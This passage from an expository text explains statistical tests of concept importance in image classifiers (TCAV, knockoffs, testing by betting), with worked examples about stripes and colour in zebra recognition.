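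They also ran the standard significance test, with 500 fits per CAV and a Bonferroni correction. Across all types of CAV, all but a few scores were significant. The test could not distinguish the accurate CAVs from the diverted ones, because both give scores that differ reliably from 0.5.

On this measure, a CAV that pointed exactly the wrong way would get the best possible result, because scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5. In a third network, ResNet18, all types of CAV reached the maximum distance of 0.5. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the way ResNet18 spreads a concept over the whole image. Another possibility is that only linear steps follow the last layer, in which case any CAV scores 0 or 1 and reaches the maximum automatically.

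They found stronger evidence when they tried to make networks unlearn a shortcut. They added timestamps to 1 percent of the melanoma training images, and VGG16 learned to rely on them. When every test image had a timestamp, its accuracy was 28 percent. They then trained it further with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp CAV. Accuracy rose to 36 percent with a support-vector CAV and to 69 percent with a pattern-based one. The difference was much smaller in a ResNet-50, which reached 68 percent with the support-vector CAV and 71 percent with the pattern-based one.

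Pattern-based CAVs exclude only variation that is unrelated to the concept label. If striped images are more often black and white than the comparison images, the difference between the two sets' averages, and therefore the CAV, includes colour. The misleading CAV in this section's first example was a difference of means. The analyst can avoid the problem by matching the two sets, for instance by pairing each striped object with an unstriped one of the same colours.

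### Marginal and conditional importance

If matched images are hard to find, the analyst can instead measure how much of each concept every image contains and separate the effects statistically. This requires choosing between a marginal test, which checks whether the network's output varies with a concept, and a conditional test, which checks whether the output still varies with the concept among images that are alike in all the other concepts measured.

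Suppose a network responds to stripes and ignores colour, so it gives tigers a high zebra output too. The table shows its average zebra output for 1,000 invented images.

| Images | Number | Average zebra output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Striped, black and white | 200 | 0.8 |
| Striped, coloured | 50 | 0.8 |
| Unstriped, black and white | 50 | 0.1 |
| Unstriped, coloured | 700 | 0.1 |

The average output is 0.8 for striped images and 0.1 for unstriped ones. It is 0.66 for black-and-white images and 0.15 for coloured ones. Because most black-and-white images here are also striped, a marginal test would find both concepts important.

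A conditional test measures a concept's effect among images that match on the related concept. Among striped images, the output is 0.8 whether they are black and white or coloured, and among unstriped images it is 0.1 either way. Colour therefore makes no difference once we know whether an image has stripes. Among black-and-white images, stripes raise the output from 0.1 to 0.8, so the test would identify stripes, but not colour, as having an effect.

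The marginal result is still correct in that knowing an image is black and white helps someone guess this network's output, but it misleads an analyst who takes it to mean that the network uses colour.

### Knockoffs: comparing each concept with a synthetic copy

*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) adapts a statistical method to test many concepts at once, each conditional on the others. The method creates a synthetic copy of each concept, called a knockoff, and tests whether the real concept is more useful than its copy for predicting the class.

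1. Split the images into two parts. Use the first to train a network that turns an image into a list of concept values, either with labelled concepts or by letting the network find its own.
2. Compute the concept values for the images in the second part.
3. Generate a knockoff of each concept without looking at the class labels. The knockoffs have to relate to one another and to the other concepts as the originals do, so that swapping any concept with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
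4. Fit a linear model that predicts the class from all the concepts and all the knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero.
5. For each concept, subtract the size of the knockoff's coefficient from the size of the concept's own:

W = |coefficient of the concept| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

6. Choose the target false discovery rate *q*. Find the smallest threshold *t* for which

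(1 + number of concepts with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of concepts with W ≥ t) ≤ q

7. Select every concept with W ≥ t.

The threshold works because an unimportant concept is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many unimportant concepts have strongly positive values. Suppose 12 concepts have W values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, −0.3, 0.25, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.05, and *q* is 0.2.

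| t | W ≥ t | W ≤ −t | Estimated share of false discoveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 2 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

The smallest threshold that meets the target is 0.40, so the method selects seven concepts. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method either selects none or selects at least 1/*q* concepts. That minimum is 10 when *q* is 0.1 and 20 when *q* is 0.05. At either level, the method can't select anything in a study of three or four concepts, however strong their effects are.

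The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to meet the swapping condition. If the concept values follow a multivariate normal distribution, the knockoffs only need to reproduce their means, variances and correlations. For other distributions, Xu and colleagues train a second network to generate knockoffs, which meet the condition only approximately. Xu and colleagues also assume that a linear model links the concepts to the class.

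A concept counts as unimportant if its coefficient in that linear model is zero. A concept related to the class only through another measured concept has a coefficient of zero, even though it would help predict the class on its own. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe unimportant concepts as having neither a direct nor an indirect effect on the class.

The error rate was measured on artificial classes that depended on a known subset of concepts from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces. With the target rate *q* set to 0.1, the knockoff method kept the average share of false discoveries below 0.1 over ten trials, both with labelled concepts and with concepts learned by the network. Selecting every concept with a nonzero coefficient in a penalised regression, without knockoffs, pushed the share above 0.1 in most settings.

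On real classes the lists were too long to be very useful. For handwritten digits in six colours, the method selected more than 80 percent of the concepts the network had found, including colour and brightness, which should not matter for recognising a digit. This is probably because the learned concepts are impure, so a "colour" value also carries a little information about shape. Its coefficient is then small but not zero, so selecting it is not a false discovery in the statistical sense.

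Xu and colleagues respond by adding a penalty during training that favours predictions that rely on few concepts. With the penalty, the method no longer selected colour and brightness in their example. But the penalty changes the concepts and the classifier, so the method can't be used to explain an already trained network.

### Testing by betting

In *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, Teneggi and Sulam test whether concepts matter to an existing network's predictions. They measure the amount of a concept in an image as the dot product of the image's activations with a concept vector. The vector can be a CAV, but they mostly use models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in the same space, so the vector for stripes can be the embedding of the word "stripes". Their marginal null hypothesis is that the network's output is statistically independent of the amount of the concept.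 Their conditional null hypothesis is that the two are independent given the amounts of all the other concepts being tested.

The test is a series of bets against the null hypothesis. For the conditional version, it works like this for black-and-white colouring:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Take a new image and record the zebra output, the amount of black-and-white colouring and the amounts of the other concepts.
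3. Make a synthetic record by replacing the amount of colouring with a random value typical of images with the same amounts of the other concepts.
4. Score both records with a function, learned from earlier images, that gives higher values to records that look real. The payoff is a number between −1 and 1, and it is positive if the real record scores higher.
5. Update the wealth: new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff). The stake is the fraction of the wealth bet on this image, and an algorithm sets it from the results so far.
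6. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at a significance level of 0.05. Otherwise go on to the next image.

In the invented network, colour has no effect once stripes are known, so real and synthetic records look alike and the payoffs average zero. When stripes are tested, some synthetic records combine a high zebra output with no stripes, which no real record does. The scoring function learns to recognise these synthetic records, so the wealth grows.

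Under the null hypothesis every bet is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1. The probability of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1/20, because a higher probability would push the expected wealth above 1. This holds however long the betting goes on, so the analyst can check the wealth after every image and stop at any time. Each bet uses a new image, while another run of the standard TCAV test adds no new images.

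Concepts with stronger effects reach the limit sooner, and Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how many images this takes. With a constant stake of 0.5, a concept whose payoff was always 0.3 would multiply the wealth by 1.15 with each image, and would reach the limit and count as important after 22 images. With a payoff of 0.1, it would take 62 images. In their experiments, harder cases took longer, but Teneggi and Sulam have not proved that the ranking is reliable. When they test several concepts, they add a correction that controls the false discovery rate.

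The experiments covered eight models that combine images and text. For each of ten kinds of animal, they compared the ten highest-ranked concepts with a list of the animal's attributes. The F1 score, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), was 0.65 for the marginal betting test, 0.57 for the conditional one and 0.53 for a comparison method that approximates the class labels with a linear model of the concepts. The betting tests' rankings also agreed more across the eight models than the comparison method's did.

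Teneggi and Sulam's third test applies to a single image. It fixes some of the image's concept amounts, generates many activations that match them, and checks whether also fixing the amount of one more concept changes the predictions. On bird photographs, the concepts this test found important matched the attributes people had marked in each picture, with an F1 score of 0.93.

Such lists record which attributes an animal has, not which ones the network uses. If a network ignores a zebra's hooves, a correct test will leave them out and lose points for it. The conditional test is especially likely to lose points, because it should also leave out attributes that add nothing to the others. The scores show that the results are plausible, but they don't measure how often the tests are wrong. Teneggi and Sulam rely on their proofs and on experiments with synthetic data for that.

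### What the conditional tests cost

Both methods need a model of how the concepts occur together, either to generate knockoffs or to draw the synthetic values. If the model is poor, the synthetic records differ from the real ones even when the concept is irrelevant, and the test can give a false positive. Teneggi and Sulam keep the task manageable by testing about 20 concepts or fewer, but their sampler's running time still grows with the square of the number of images.

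The result also depends on which concepts are on the list. If the analyst adds "zebra pattern", stripes may no longer be significant, because they add little once the zebra pattern is known. If the analyst leaves out stripes, colour may become significant. A report that a concept matters "given the others" should therefore list those other concepts.

Conditioning doesn't fix a bad concept vector. If the vector for stripes points partly towards black-and-white colouring, the measured amount of stripes includes some colour, so holding that measurement constant doesn't hold the true amount of stripes constant. The checks on similarity and position are as necessary here as for TCAV.

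The null hypotheses also differ from TCAV's. TCAV measures how a small step along the concept's direction would change the output, while the betting tests examine how the output varies with the concept across real images. Suppose a network's output equals its first activation, and its second activation measures black-and-white colouring exactly. The output's gradient along the colouring direction is zero, so a perfect CAV would show no effect. If the two activations tend to rise together across images, the marginal betting test would still reject its null hypothesis. Teneggi and Sulam prove that, for a linear classifier, zero sensitivity to a concept is not equivalent to independence from it.

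Xu and colleagues use knockoffs to test whether a concept helps to predict the class labels, not the network's predictions. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose that only the 200 striped, black-and-white images show zebras. Colour then helps to predict the label even when stripes are known, because it distinguishes zebras from tigers. The next table shows the result each test should give for that network with enough data and, for knockoffs, enough other concepts on the list.

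| Test | What it asks | Stripes | Black and white |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAV, accurate CAVs | Does a small step towards the concept raise the output? | Yes | No |
| TCAV, entangled CAVs | The same, for a mixture of both concepts | Yes | Yes |
| Marginal betting test | Does the output vary with the concept? | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional betting test | Does the output vary with the concept, given the other? | Yes | No |
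| Knockoffs | Does the concept help to predict the label, given the other? | Yes | Yes |

Conditional tests lose power when concepts nearly always occur together. If only two of the 250 striped images were coloured and only two of the 250 black-and-white images were unstriped, only four images would show one concept without the other. Neither concept might then test as significant, even if the network relied entirely on stripes. In E3, every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red, so no statistical method can separate the two concepts using the existing images. The analyst would have to make new images, such as red squares and blue triangles, and see how the network responds.
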